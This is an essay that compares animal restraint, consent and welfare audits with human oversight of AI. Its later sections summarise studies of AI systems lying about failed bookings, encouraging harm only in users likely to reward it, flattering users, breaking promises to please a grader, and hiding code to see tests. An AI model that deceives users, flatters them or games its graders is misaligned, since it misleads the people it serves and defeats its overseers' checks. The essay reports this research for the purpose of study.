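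It is similarly hard to tell why someone follows an AI's advice. Suppose an AI drafts a man's letters and he sends nearly all of them unchanged. He may think they are good. But if rejecting a draft means spending an hour writing his own, he may send letters he doesn't much like. The company could make rejecting a draft easier by offering a second one. It could also check his choices, as the researchers checked Blue's, by occasionally including a poor draft, with his permission, and telling him before the letter went out. If he approved the poor drafts as readily as the good ones, his approval would be little evidence that he thought a letter was good.

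People may also stop objecting. If the AI declines invitations on the man's behalf, he might complain at first and later fall silent. He may have come to appreciate his free evenings, or he may have got tired of losing because the AI had a persuasive answer to every complaint. How the AI responded to his earlier complaints would help to show which. If it changed course after some of them, he had reason to think another would work, so his silence is better evidence that he is content.

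Even contented silence isn't consent. *Surveying the Geneva impasse* gives the example of a paramedic who treats an unconscious accident victim. The victim doesn't resist, and would presumably want the treatment, but hasn't consented to it. Ideas about sexual consent have similarly moved from "no means no" to "yes means yes", partly because people who are drunk or under pressure may not say no. *Shifting the Blame* also describes a more recent view, that even a yes is meaningful only if the person was really free to say yes or no.

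### What speech adds

A person can say much more than a horse with three boards. She can give her reasons, ask what will happen if she refuses, or agree to one part of a proposal and reject the rest. She can say whether she wants something or just doesn't mind it. She can also complain tomorrow about what an AI did today, whereas a dog could only be more reluctant next time.

A spoken yes can rest on a misunderstanding. In an example from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), Daria thinks she is proposing to kiss Ezra, while he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough. His yes isn't consent to a kiss. People also say yes out of politeness or fear of the person asking, and then the word is no better evidence of agreement than a dog's stillness. A very capable AI could worsen the problem by learning which wording of a question gets a yes most often.

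An AI could check for misunderstanding by asking a person to explain, in her own words, what she has agreed to and what she thinks would happen if she refused. Suppose it asks a woman whether it may share her calendar with her employer, and she says yes. If she then says she expects to lose her job if she refuses, the AI has learned that she is afraid of her employer, but not whether she is willing to share her calendar.

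## When a refusal may be overridden by restraint

A cat that hisses, scratches and backs into the corner of its carrier is clearly refusing, but the vet may still wrap it in a towel and give it an injection. This is restraint, which means limiting an animal's movement by hand, equipment or drugs. Even handlers who train with rewards and watch closely for fear sometimes use it, so they need to decide when they may override a refusal they understand.

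### Restraint by hand

Holding an animal by hand is the quickest way to restrain it, and the handler can let go immediately if something goes wrong. Carly Moody, then a doctoral student at the University of Guelph in Canada, and her colleagues tested how much the firmness of the hold matters. Finka, a member of the cat charity iCatCare's wellbeing panel, describes the experiment. Handlers restrained 51 shelter cats for two minutes each during a typical health examination. They held some cats lightly, letting them stand, sit or lie as they preferred. They held the others in what vets call full-body restraint, laying them on their sides, gripping their front and back legs and putting a forearm across their necks.

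Cats were 8.2 times as likely to struggle in a full hold as in a light one, according to AVMA's *Study looks at which method proves best to restrain cats* (2019). After release, the lightly held cats were 6.1 times as likely to stay on the table. The full hold also made cats breathe faster and lick their lips more. Handlers took significantly longer to get cats into the full hold, according to Nappier's *Veterinary feline exams*.

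The experiment used healthy cats, but vets often use the full hold on frightened or aggressive ones, so its results can't show that a light hold would work on a cat that is trying to bite. However, cats that had been unfriendly to a stranger beforehand had wider pupils in the full hold than in the light one, which suggests that the full hold may be hardest on the cats most often held that way.

Firm restraint can also cause the resistance that seems to justify it. Suriya-Arunroj, Chimngam and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Training in First-Generation Long-Tailed Macaques (Macaca fascicularis)*, warn that forceful restraint can make monkeys more fearful and defensive, and procedures more dangerous. A handler who grips harder whenever an animal struggles may therefore never learn that it would have stood still under a gentler grip. Barrios and colleagues no longer consider physical restriction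 an appropriate way to handle cats, and advise against bags, nets and gloves. Finka would reserve the full hold for exceptional cases in which safety requires it.

### Restraint by equipment

Chutes, cages and chairs can hold animals that are too strong or dangerous to hold by hand. They also make it easy to hold an animal for too long, because the handler doesn't get tired.

Laboratories have the most explicit rules on restraint. In the United States, both the Animal Welfare Act and the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, the standard reference work, allow restraint only when research requires it and for the least time possible (Houser, Ramsey and colleagues, 2021, *Improved Training and Semen Collection Outcomes Using the Closed Box Chair*). Upstate Medical University treats anything over 15 minutes as prolonged restraint, which researchers should avoid unless the study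 depends on it and the university's animal committee approves. Kansas State University's *Guideline #2* tells researchers to consider alternatives and to train animals with rewards to accept the restraint device. At UCLA, if restraint causes a health problem that the vet considers serious, the animal's well-being takes priority over the experiment.

In these rules, "necessary" means necessary for the research. A macaque gains nothing by sitting in a restraint chair, and it has no say in whether the study is worth doing. The rules can still spare it much distress, because researchers who look for a milder device often find one.

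Houser and colleagues needed semen samples from 34 male macaques. For the traditional open chair, staff hook a pole to a collar round the monkey's neck, steer it into the chair and fasten its neck and limbs. Their alternative was a clear plastic box that the monkey enters directly from its cage. The box holds its waist and legs but leaves its neck and arms free. All 14 monkeys trained for the box learned to use it, in an average of 201 minutes. Only 15 of the 20 trained for the open chair learned to accept it, and they took an average of 412 minutes. The study used existing records rather than a randomised trial, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In both chairs, staff collected the samples by electrical stimulation without sedation, so the procedure itself was still unpleasant in the box.

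Slaughter plants use equipment for speed as well as safety. *Assessing the use of a mechanical rump pusher* (Wigham and French, 2025) covers 815 cattle at a Scottish plant that kills about 40 an hour. Each animal passes through a box before entering the stun box, where a worker stuns it. If it won't go on, an operator lowers a metal bar behind its rump and uses the bar to push it forward. Operators used the pusher on 60.3% of dairy cattle and 26.5% of beef cattle. Dairy cattle are used to people and, like the tame Holsteins in Mexico, may have little or no flight zone.

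In nearly a third of the pushes, the animal walked on after only a touch. No animal slipped or vocalised while the pusher was moving. Staff used an electric goad on only four of the 815 animals, whereas staff at a Swedish plant used one on 20.1% of cattle. Wigham and French don't attribute this difference to the pusher because they had no data from the same plant without it.

The percentages show how often operators used the pusher, which may be more often than they needed to. The exit gate was out of the camera's view, so nobody knows how long each animal had to walk forward by itself before the operator pushed. Cattle often waited in the box because the animal ahead was still in the stun box. Two-thirds slammed into a gate at least once, and those that waited longer did so more often. One animal waited in the box for over ten minutes because staff had moved it there before the worker who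 shoots the cattle came back from a break. A rule to keep restraint as brief as possible would have helped that animal more than a gentler machine.

### Restraint by drugs

Sedatives let a vet treat an animal that nobody could safely hold. Zoos have often given large hoofed animals sedatives by dart. Brando and Norman point out that darts are imprecise and can damage tissue, and that the dart or the fall afterwards can break bones or kill the animal.

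In an ordinary clinic, sedation is often kinder than force. *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats* recommends it over a traumatic experience, and advises vets to sedate the animal before its fear builds up. If the treatment isn't urgent, the vet can also stop and reschedule, which gives the owner time to train the animal or give it an anti-anxiety drug before the next visit.

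Milder calming products have a mixed record. *Cats at the Vet* describes a trial of 60 cats in which a supplement derived from milk protein had no significant effect on breathing rate. *Effectiveness of F3 feline facial pheromone analogue for acute stress reduction* appraises a trial of a spray that imitates a scent from cats' faces. Cats exposed to the spray had lower stress scores than cats exposed to a placebo, but weren't significantly easier to handle (P = 0.11). The manufacturer helped design the trial and write it up, and the treated cats were younger than the placebo group.

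A strong sedative removes an animal's ability to refuse along with its fear. Kansas State University doesn't count approved sedation as prolonged restraint, which makes sense if restraint is bad only because it frightens the animal. But if a refusal has authority, sedating the animal overrides it more completely than wrapping it in a towel does, and the animal can no longer show the vet whether to stop. The vet therefore needs a good enough reason before she sedates it.

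### Elephants that can walk away

Elephant keepers traditionally worked in what zoos call free contact. The keeper walked among the elephants and kept control as the dominant member of the herd, using rewards and a hook called an ankus. Priest (1994), in *The Changing Face of Elephant Management in the United States*, reports that elephants had killed 17 American keepers since 1976. In 1991, an elephant at the San Diego Wild Animal Park, where Priest worked, accidentally stepped on a keeper and killed her.

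The park was already testing an alternative, protected contact, in which the keeper stays behind a barrier. The elephants learn that a whistle means food, then to touch a foam target that the keeper uses to position them. A bull named Chico would stand beside the barrier and put his ear through a gap for a blood sample. He could leave whenever he liked, and the elephants got their normal hay and alfalfa as well as the treats they earned. Keepers still got access to him nearly every time.

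When steel bars separate a keeper from a bull elephant, the keeper can safely let him wander off and try again later. Without the bars, a keeper standing next to him couldn't risk letting him disobey. Some refusals are dangerous only because of how people have arranged things, and it may be better to change the arrangement than to overcome the refusal.

Wilson, Perdue and colleagues (2015), in *Rates of reinforcement and measures of compliance in free and protected contact*, watched keepers bathe elephants under both systems. In protected contact, keepers gave food almost eight times as often, and the elephants refused more requests. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the elephants may have been exercising choice. The elephants may also have found the new requests less clear, but animals that can safely refuse would probably do so sometimes. The elephants remained manageable even though they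 were free to refuse. Wilson, Kelling and Perdue (2026), in *A longitudinal exploration of protected contact and positive reinforcement training in elephants*, found that elephants still did most of what keepers asked nearly 20 years after the change to protected contact.

An elephant can end a session by walking away, but staff may still carry out the procedure. San Diego planned to try training first, then a hydraulic restraint chute, and drugs in rare cases. Captive elephants often have foot problems, and *Assessing the Psychological Priorities for Optimising Captive Asian Elephant (Elephas maximus) Welfare* acknowledges that letting them refuse care can conflict with keeping them healthy.

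British zoos will have to make the same change. Defra, the environment department, will bring a new edition of its *Standards of modern zoo practice* (2012) into effect in May 2027. The new edition requires zoos to phase out free contact, the ankus and electric goads by 1 January 2030. It allows them to physically restrain elephants only in exceptional circumstances, and they must record how long each restraint lasts.

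### A vaccination and an operation

Pepper and Healey compare two cats whose refusals could harm them. One is Hubert, the stray that Dan leaves in the snow. A deadly virus is spreading among the local street cats, and Hubert is at serious risk unless he is vaccinated. The vaccine isn't very painful and has no harmful side effects, but Dan would have to catch Hubert and confine him while he resisted. Pepper and Healey assume that only Hubert would suffer without the vaccine, so Dan can't appeal to the safety of other cats. They conclude that Dan may catch him, because nobody can explain the vaccine to a cat.

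The other cat, Sorensen, is a pet who needs surgery for a condition that isn't life-threatening. Without it, he may have some discomfort or move less easily. He is terrified of the vet, and his last visit was traumatic for everyone. Sorensen understands surgery no better than Hubert understands viruses, so he has no authority over the decision either. Yet Pepper and Healey think his owner, Kristin, may do best to leave him at home.

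Both cats' wishes still count, even though they aren't binding. The virus easily outweighs Hubert's wish to be left alone, but Sorensen's fear and wish to avoid the vet can outweigh a stiff leg.

Kristin shouldn't weigh the operation's benefit against Sorensen's terror too soon, though, because his terror depends partly on how people handle him. If a drug given at home or a few weeks of training would remove most of it, the operation might become worth having.

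### Conditions for overriding an animal

Pepper and Healey don't offer a checklist, but their cases and the handling rules together suggest that a handler may override an animal's refusal for its own good only if:

- the animal will probably suffer serious harm otherwise;
- it can't understand the reason for acting, and nobody can bring it to understand;
- no milder means would work, including waiting;
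- she still gives weight to its wishes, by restraining it as little and as briefly as she can and giving up if the restraint would do more harm than good.

An elephant with an infected foot could meet these conditions once training had failed. A steer in front of a stun box couldn't, since going forward does it no good, and neither could a macaque in a laboratory chair. People who defend slaughter or animal research need some other argument for restraint. So does someone who grabs a dog to stop it from biting a child, although that argument is much easier to make.

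A handler may also be the reason that no milder means are available. A clinic that never trains its patients and books every visit for fifteen minutes will keep finding that it has no alternative to force. That may be true on the day, and the cat may still need its injection. But the clinic should change its appointments rather than treat each struggle as a separate emergency.

### People who can be told the reason

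A competent adult rarely meets the condition about understanding, because others can explain the reason to her. If she then understands and still refuses, no one may override her because of the danger, just as a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient in danger who has said no.

Suppose a man who lives alone has an AI that controls his heating. He hates the cold and has told it to leave the boiler on all night, whatever happens. One evening, a sensor detects carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that people can't smell. The AI could switch the boiler off silently, but he is awake in the next room, so it should tell him. He will almost certainly turn the boiler off himself. Or he may reply that the sensor is faulty and that a new one beside it detects no gas, which the AI didn't know.

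An AI that was sure of its own judgement might treat his disagreement as proof that he hadn't understood. People would then keep their authority only as long as they agreed with the AI. A fairer test is whether he can say what the gas does and what the AI expects to happen. If he can, he has understood the warning, even if he doesn't believe it.

### No time to explain

Now suppose the man is asleep and the gas level is rising fast. The AI should switch off the boiler and sound an alarm. It can't give him the reason in time, and the gas could kill him, while a cold bedroom would do him little harm. He did say "whatever happens", but he was probably thinking of his gas bill rather than a danger to his life.

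This permission lasts only while time is short. Once he is awake and safe, the AI has to tell him what it did and let him decide what to do about the boiler. The laboratory rule that restraint be as brief as possible applies well here. An AI should also prefer steps that people can undo, such as holding a suspicious payment until the account's owner wakes up instead of cancelling it and closing the account.

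Many emergencies are predictable, even if their timing isn't. The AI could have asked the man about gas leaks when he first gave it control of the heating, just as a vet can plan for a cat she knows will be frightened. Designers can also make refusal safer, as the zoos did with their barrier. A system that gives people three seconds to object to its decisions will often have no time to explain them, but that limit is a choice made by whoever designed it.

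### Temporary incapacity

Carbon monoxide can also make people confused. Suppose the man wakes up, can't say what day it is, and orders the AI to turn the boiler back on. He can't now understand why it should stay off, though he could have an hour ago and probably will be able to again tomorrow. The AI may leave the boiler off and call an ambulance.

The AI has good evidence besides the order that he is confused, because the sensor has detected gas and he has lost track of the day. An AI that inferred incapacity only from a decision it thought foolish would again be treating disagreement as misunderstanding.

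The man's incapacity doesn't entitle the AI to make his other decisions. If the AI has been urging him to change his pension, it must leave that until he recovers, because the decision isn't urgent. His wishes still count, as Hubert's do. If he wants to sit on the front step rather than at his neighbour's, and the step is safe, the AI has no reason to argue.

A decision someone made while clear-headed matters more than what they say when they no longer are. Some patients refuse blood transfusions in writing, knowing that they may die as a result, and a doctor shouldn't overrule them once they are unconscious. An AI should likewise respect a refusal that someone made with the particular danger in mind.

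### A reason that no person could follow

The hardest case is one in which people are awake, clear-headed and have plenty of time, but could never understand the AI's reasons. Suppose an AI far more capable than people correctly concludes that a slow chemical change in the sea will kill most of them within ten years. It can prevent this by releasing a substance into the oceans. It has tried to explain the chemistry, but even the best scientists can't follow it, and people vote against the release.

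The argument for acting is that people are now in Hubert's position. They face a terrible harm, they can't understand the reason, and persuasion has failed. They plainly want to live, so they would surely agree if they understood. It's hard to see what Conitzer's ants gained when their humans held back the antifungal. Anyone who accepts that Dan should be allowed to catch Hubert seems to need a reason other than pride for treating people differently.

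Hubert's case is convincing because readers know what a virus is. Dan's neighbours know too, and any vet could tell him if he had misidentified the disease. Nobody can check the AI in the same way. The story stipulates that the AI is right, but the people in it don't know that. A mistaken AI would tell them the same thing just as sincerely, and an AI that wanted control of the oceans for its own purposes would have reason to say it too.

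Even a very reliable AI would probably be wrong most of the times it made such a claim, if real cases were rare enough. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 involves a real catastrophe that only the AI can understand, and that it always recognises one. Suppose it also sees a catastrophe by mistake in one out of every 1,000 other decisions. In 10,000 decisions, it will then raise one true alarm and about ten false ones. The chance that any given alarm is true is

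1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

although the AI judges 99.9% of all the decisions correctly. These numbers are invented, and a dishonest AI would make the result worse.

A 9% chance of saving most of humanity would be worth a great deal if the release were harmless when the alarm was false, but then people would have little reason to vote against it. If the release could poison the sea, acting on every alarm would mean taking that risk on about ten false alarms for each real one. A rule that lets an AI override people whenever the danger is great enough also rewards the AI for describing dangers as great.

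The better reason for holding back is that people can decide whether to trust an explanation they can't check, as surgical patients do. They can weigh what could go wrong with the release and how often the AI's earlier predictions came true. If they then say no, they understand what they are refusing, so the condition for overriding them isn't met.

The AI should therefore hold back. If it was right, most people will die when it could have saved them, and that is a grave loss even if it had no authority to act. It can still do a great deal to avoid that outcome, including things that Dan could never do for Hubert. It could look for a smaller release that people would accept as a trial, or predict something they could check, such as which bay will lose its fish first and in which month. If the fish died there in that month, people would have an understandable reason to believe the AI, even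 if they still couldn't follow the chemistry.

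## Whether anyone can check the stronger party

Cattle can't tell anyone afterward that a stockman hit them, so other people have to check how he treats them. Those people understand cattle handling about as well as he does. People who wanted to check a very capable AI could complain for themselves, but they would understand less than the AI does.

### Counting prods and falls

American feedlots use counts like Grandin's in an audit called the Beef Quality Assurance (BQA) Feedyard Assessment. An assessor watches up to 100 cattle go through the chute and counts six kinds of trouble, each with a fixed limit. Yost and colleagues collected the results of 86 visits to 39 Texas feedlots.

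| What the assessor counts | Share of cattle allowed | Failures recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Touched with an electric prod | Under 10% | 15 |
| Stumbled or tripped on leaving the chute | Under 10% | 8 |
| Caught badly by the head and not readjusted | None | 5 |
| Vocalised in the chute before any procedure | Under 5% | 3 |
| Fell on leaving the chute | Under 2% | 1 |
| Jumped or ran on leaving the chute | Under 25% | 1 |

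Fixed limits leave little room for excuses. If handlers use the prod on 12 cattle out of 100, the yard fails, even if the cattle were unusually stubborn that morning. But the counts don't identify what the handlers did wrong. A steer may stumble because someone rushed it or because the floor was wet.

The assessors therefore also filled in the Stockman's Scorecard, which rates the handler. Each stockman starts with 100 points and loses five or ten for each listed mistake, such as five for using the prod at the wrong time and ten for using it as the main way to move cattle. Scores ranged from 20 to 100 and averaged 84.5. The average was 90.0 where the yard passed the audit and 74.3 where it failed.

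Yost and colleagues compared the two tools using Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. The strongest correlation, −0.51, was between a stockman's score for noise and physical contact and the number of cattle touched with a prod. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the same assessor filled in both tools, and they partly measure the same thing, since the Scorecard takes off points for misusing the prod.

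The correlation between a stockman's total score and the number of cattle that vocalised was weaker, at −0.31, but it is more informative because it connects what he did with how the cattle reacted. Its square is about 0.1, so differences in the stockmen's scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation in the rankings.

### What an audit misses

Twenty-four of the 39 feedlots failed on at least one visit, but 16 of those 24 passed on another. An assessor who came only on the good day would have approved them. Suppose a yard would fail on one working day in three. The chance that it passes k randomly timed visits in a row is

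(1 − 1/3)^k

which is 67% for one visit and still 30% for three.

This assumes that handlers behave normally in front of an assessor. They may not, especially when they know about the visit in advance, as they probably did in Texas. *Animal Welfare during Transport and Slaughter of Cattle* (Nicolaisen, Langkabel and colleagues, 2023), a review of 19 European studies, describes slaughterhouse staff who avoided rough handling because researchers were watching. But the staff soon got used to the observers, and some rough handling still occurred. An observer may therefore learn more in a week than in an hour. A permanent camera could have the same advantage, but only if somebody watches the recordings and the camera points at the right place. In the Scottish plant that Wigham and French studied, the exit gate was out of view.

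An audit also misses any harm it doesn't count. None of the six BQA counts covers noise, for example. Nicolaisen and colleagues cite measurements from three abattoirs where noise averaged between 88.8 and 93.0 decibels, although the recommended maximum is 80. They also cite a study in which cattle's hearts beat fastest shortly before slaughter. Abattoirs can't afford to monitor heart rates routinely, so a steer that walks quietly to the stunning box with a racing heart would pass the audit.

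Inspectors sometimes check what is easy to check instead of what matters. On long journeys, lorry drivers stop so that cattle can eat, drink and rest. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare of cattle during transport*, advised the European Commission that cattle crowded together on a parked lorry don't get the food, water and rest they stopped for, and that they have to leave the lorry to recover. An inspector who looked at the driver's log would find a rest break even though the cattle had not rested.

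Nielsen and colleagues also point out that scientists have no agreed definition of an animal that is fit to travel. The people who decide whether an animal is fit may not know the existing rules. Nicolaisen and colleagues describe a survey in which 94% of livestock drivers said they were aware of the rules on fitness for transport, but only 52% answered specific questions about them correctly.

Checkers may also depend on the business they are checking. The Texas assessors worked for the Texas Cattle Feeders Association, and the feedlots they assessed were its members. In the European Union, any abattoir that slaughters more than 1,000 livestock units a year must appoint its own animal welfare officer to supervise the staff. Such checks can still be useful. The Texas assessors recorded many failures, and an in-house officer can be there on days when no outsider is. But an officer who reports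 that the line is moving too fast is asking her employer to slow it and earn less. Germany's Federal Veterinary Chamber has confirmed welfare failings in abattoirs of every size, including those large enough to need an officer.

The best evidence may be the kind that handlers can't easily alter afterwards. A skull shows how many times someone fired the stunning bolt and where it went in, and an abattoir needs only a freezer and a band saw to examine it. Bruises also stay on the carcass, as they did on the Mexican steers. A checker can use this evidence even if nobody watched the handling.

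### Approval that the AI has shaped

People can say when an AI treats them badly, and developers can use their ratings to train it. But ratings are an imperfect check, because an AI can earn a high rating without serving people well.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of what can go wrong. In its example, Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so the AI soothes them. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely happy with her AI, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

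Another of their examples puts numbers on the problem. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them if he came to believe in them. When the AI first shows him one, he rates this at −100. It turns him into a believer, so he rates each later one at +100. After n steps, his ratings add up to

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

This is positive whenever n is greater than 2, so an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him. Judging everything by his original preferences fails if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, because the AI will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

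In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and as few as 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. An auditor who tested it with 20 randomly chosen users would have a 67% chance (0.98^20) of including none of the 2%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to detect the problem. The experiments show that a model can learn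 manipulation from ratings alone, without anyone intending it. They don't show how often commercial systems do this, because the users were simulated and the models were small by today's standards.

### People who prefer the flatterer

Later experiments used real people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

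Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI that either took their side or didn't. After eight rounds, those with the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

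Nobody knew who had been at fault in these quarrels, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The other two experiments avoid this difficulty because participants imagined themselves in quarrels where the forum had blamed them. Flattery again made them more confident that they were right, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. In the second of these, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, so a label saying "written by AI" would have protected them very little.

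All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers measured their intentions after a single exchange, not their later behavior. Each experiment also compared approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may be because the critical replies made people humbler. Developers have since replaced some of the models, such as GPT-4o. Despite these limits, anyone choosing between the two kinds of AI by the participants' ratings would have chosen the one that flattered them.

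### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They used an AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025 and flag those that might lead someone to believe falsehoods, adopt Claude's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values.

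Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next message.

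Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. People seem to mark an AI down for harm they notice, but someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false.

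The study covers only one company's AI, and it can't follow people from one conversation to the next, so it will have missed anyone who regretted Claude's advice later. People also chose which conversations to rate. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the classifier was a version of Claude, so the company was partly inspecting its own product. The results were unflattering, but the authors published them, along with the instructions they gave the classifier. Other researchers can use those instructions to test other systems, but repeating the original study would require access to private conversations.

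### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

In addition to users' ratings, developers use an automated grader to score much of what a model does during training, for example by running tests on its code. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it has learned.

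In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what the model believed about the grader. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run with no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

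The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, which suggests that the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. However, in a second test that gave the late version a reason to falsify reports, its behaviour also depended heavily on what it believed about the grader.

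A stockman who is gentle only in front of an assessor presents a similar problem, but a capable model may have a better idea than he does of what its assessor is recording. Højmark and colleagues found that when they stated the grader's preference openly, models sometimes recognised the test and chose the answer that would make them look good.

### Checks that a weaker party can still use

People can check an agent more capable than they are. An assessor who could never get a steer into a chute can still count how often a handler uses the prod. But a weaker checker needs evidence that the stronger party can't easily influence. A traveller who wants to know whether her AI booked a flight should ask the airline, because the AI can't change the airline's answer by being persuasive.

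Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This happened even when the instructions didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. The method resembles examining skulls for bolt holes, though the signs are much harder to read. If a developer trained a model until the monitor stopped finding these signs, the training might just teach the model to hide them.

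Outside reviewers can find problems that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publicise. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and, on one of its standard set-ups, detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested. The model had hidden code in its interim answers to reveal information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. But a reviewer who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to be tactful, much as the Texas assessors had. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of models' behaviour before release. Such audits would be more independent if companies couldn't choose the auditors.

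Asking people later can also help. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares AI that tried to build a relationship with users and AI that avoided doing so. The relationship-building AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and the AI did not improve their long-term well-being. Someone who asked them only after the first conversation would have overestimated the benefit.

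Long delays create another problem, because many participants may drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing 63%, but no correction can fully replace their answers. Lonely people may also be more likely to keep a chatbot companion in the first place.

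A delay doesn't help if the AI goes on influencing the person throughout it. After a year of daily reassurance, Alice's opinion of her AI may be even less independent than it was after a week. She could spend a month without the AI before judging it, ask a friend who doesn't use it, or check her blood sugar, which the AI's reassurance can't lower.

Alice's power to dismiss the AI doesn't help either if she no longer wants to use that power. She could prepare for this at the start by arranging for the AI's job to end after six months unless her blood sugar has improved. She would lose only an assistant that had failed at what she hired it to do, and she could hire it again if she had truly changed her mind. She would still be free to eat whatever she liked.

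### How much better placed people are than cattle

All this may make people sound more helpless than they are. They can ask for reasons and reject bad ones. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. People can also leave. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. And unlike cattle, which have only the protection that people choose to give them, people make the laws, so they can ban manipulative systems, give reviewers access to them and sue the companies that sell them.

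People already have these large advantages, which work best against harms that somebody notices. Rejecting badly justified advice won't protect a person from an AI that can argue well for a bad conclusion, and people who are glad to hold a false belief won't sue over it.

Competition between AI systems might fill some of this gap, because a second AI could check the first and might be just as capable. It could easily find out from the airline that a booking had failed. It would probably be less useful to a man who wants to know whether he was wrong to shout at his sister. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested came from seven developers, and on average they took the user's side far more than people did, so a second model might well agree with the first. Developers who compete for users also have a reason to keep their models flattering, since people preferred the flattering answers.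 He might get a better answer by describing the quarrel without saying which of the two he is.

He could also ask his sister, who was there, unlike the AI, and has no reason to flatter him. But people have this kind of check only while they keep talking to each other, and someone who takes every quarrel to an AI first may no longer be willing to listen by the time he calls her.
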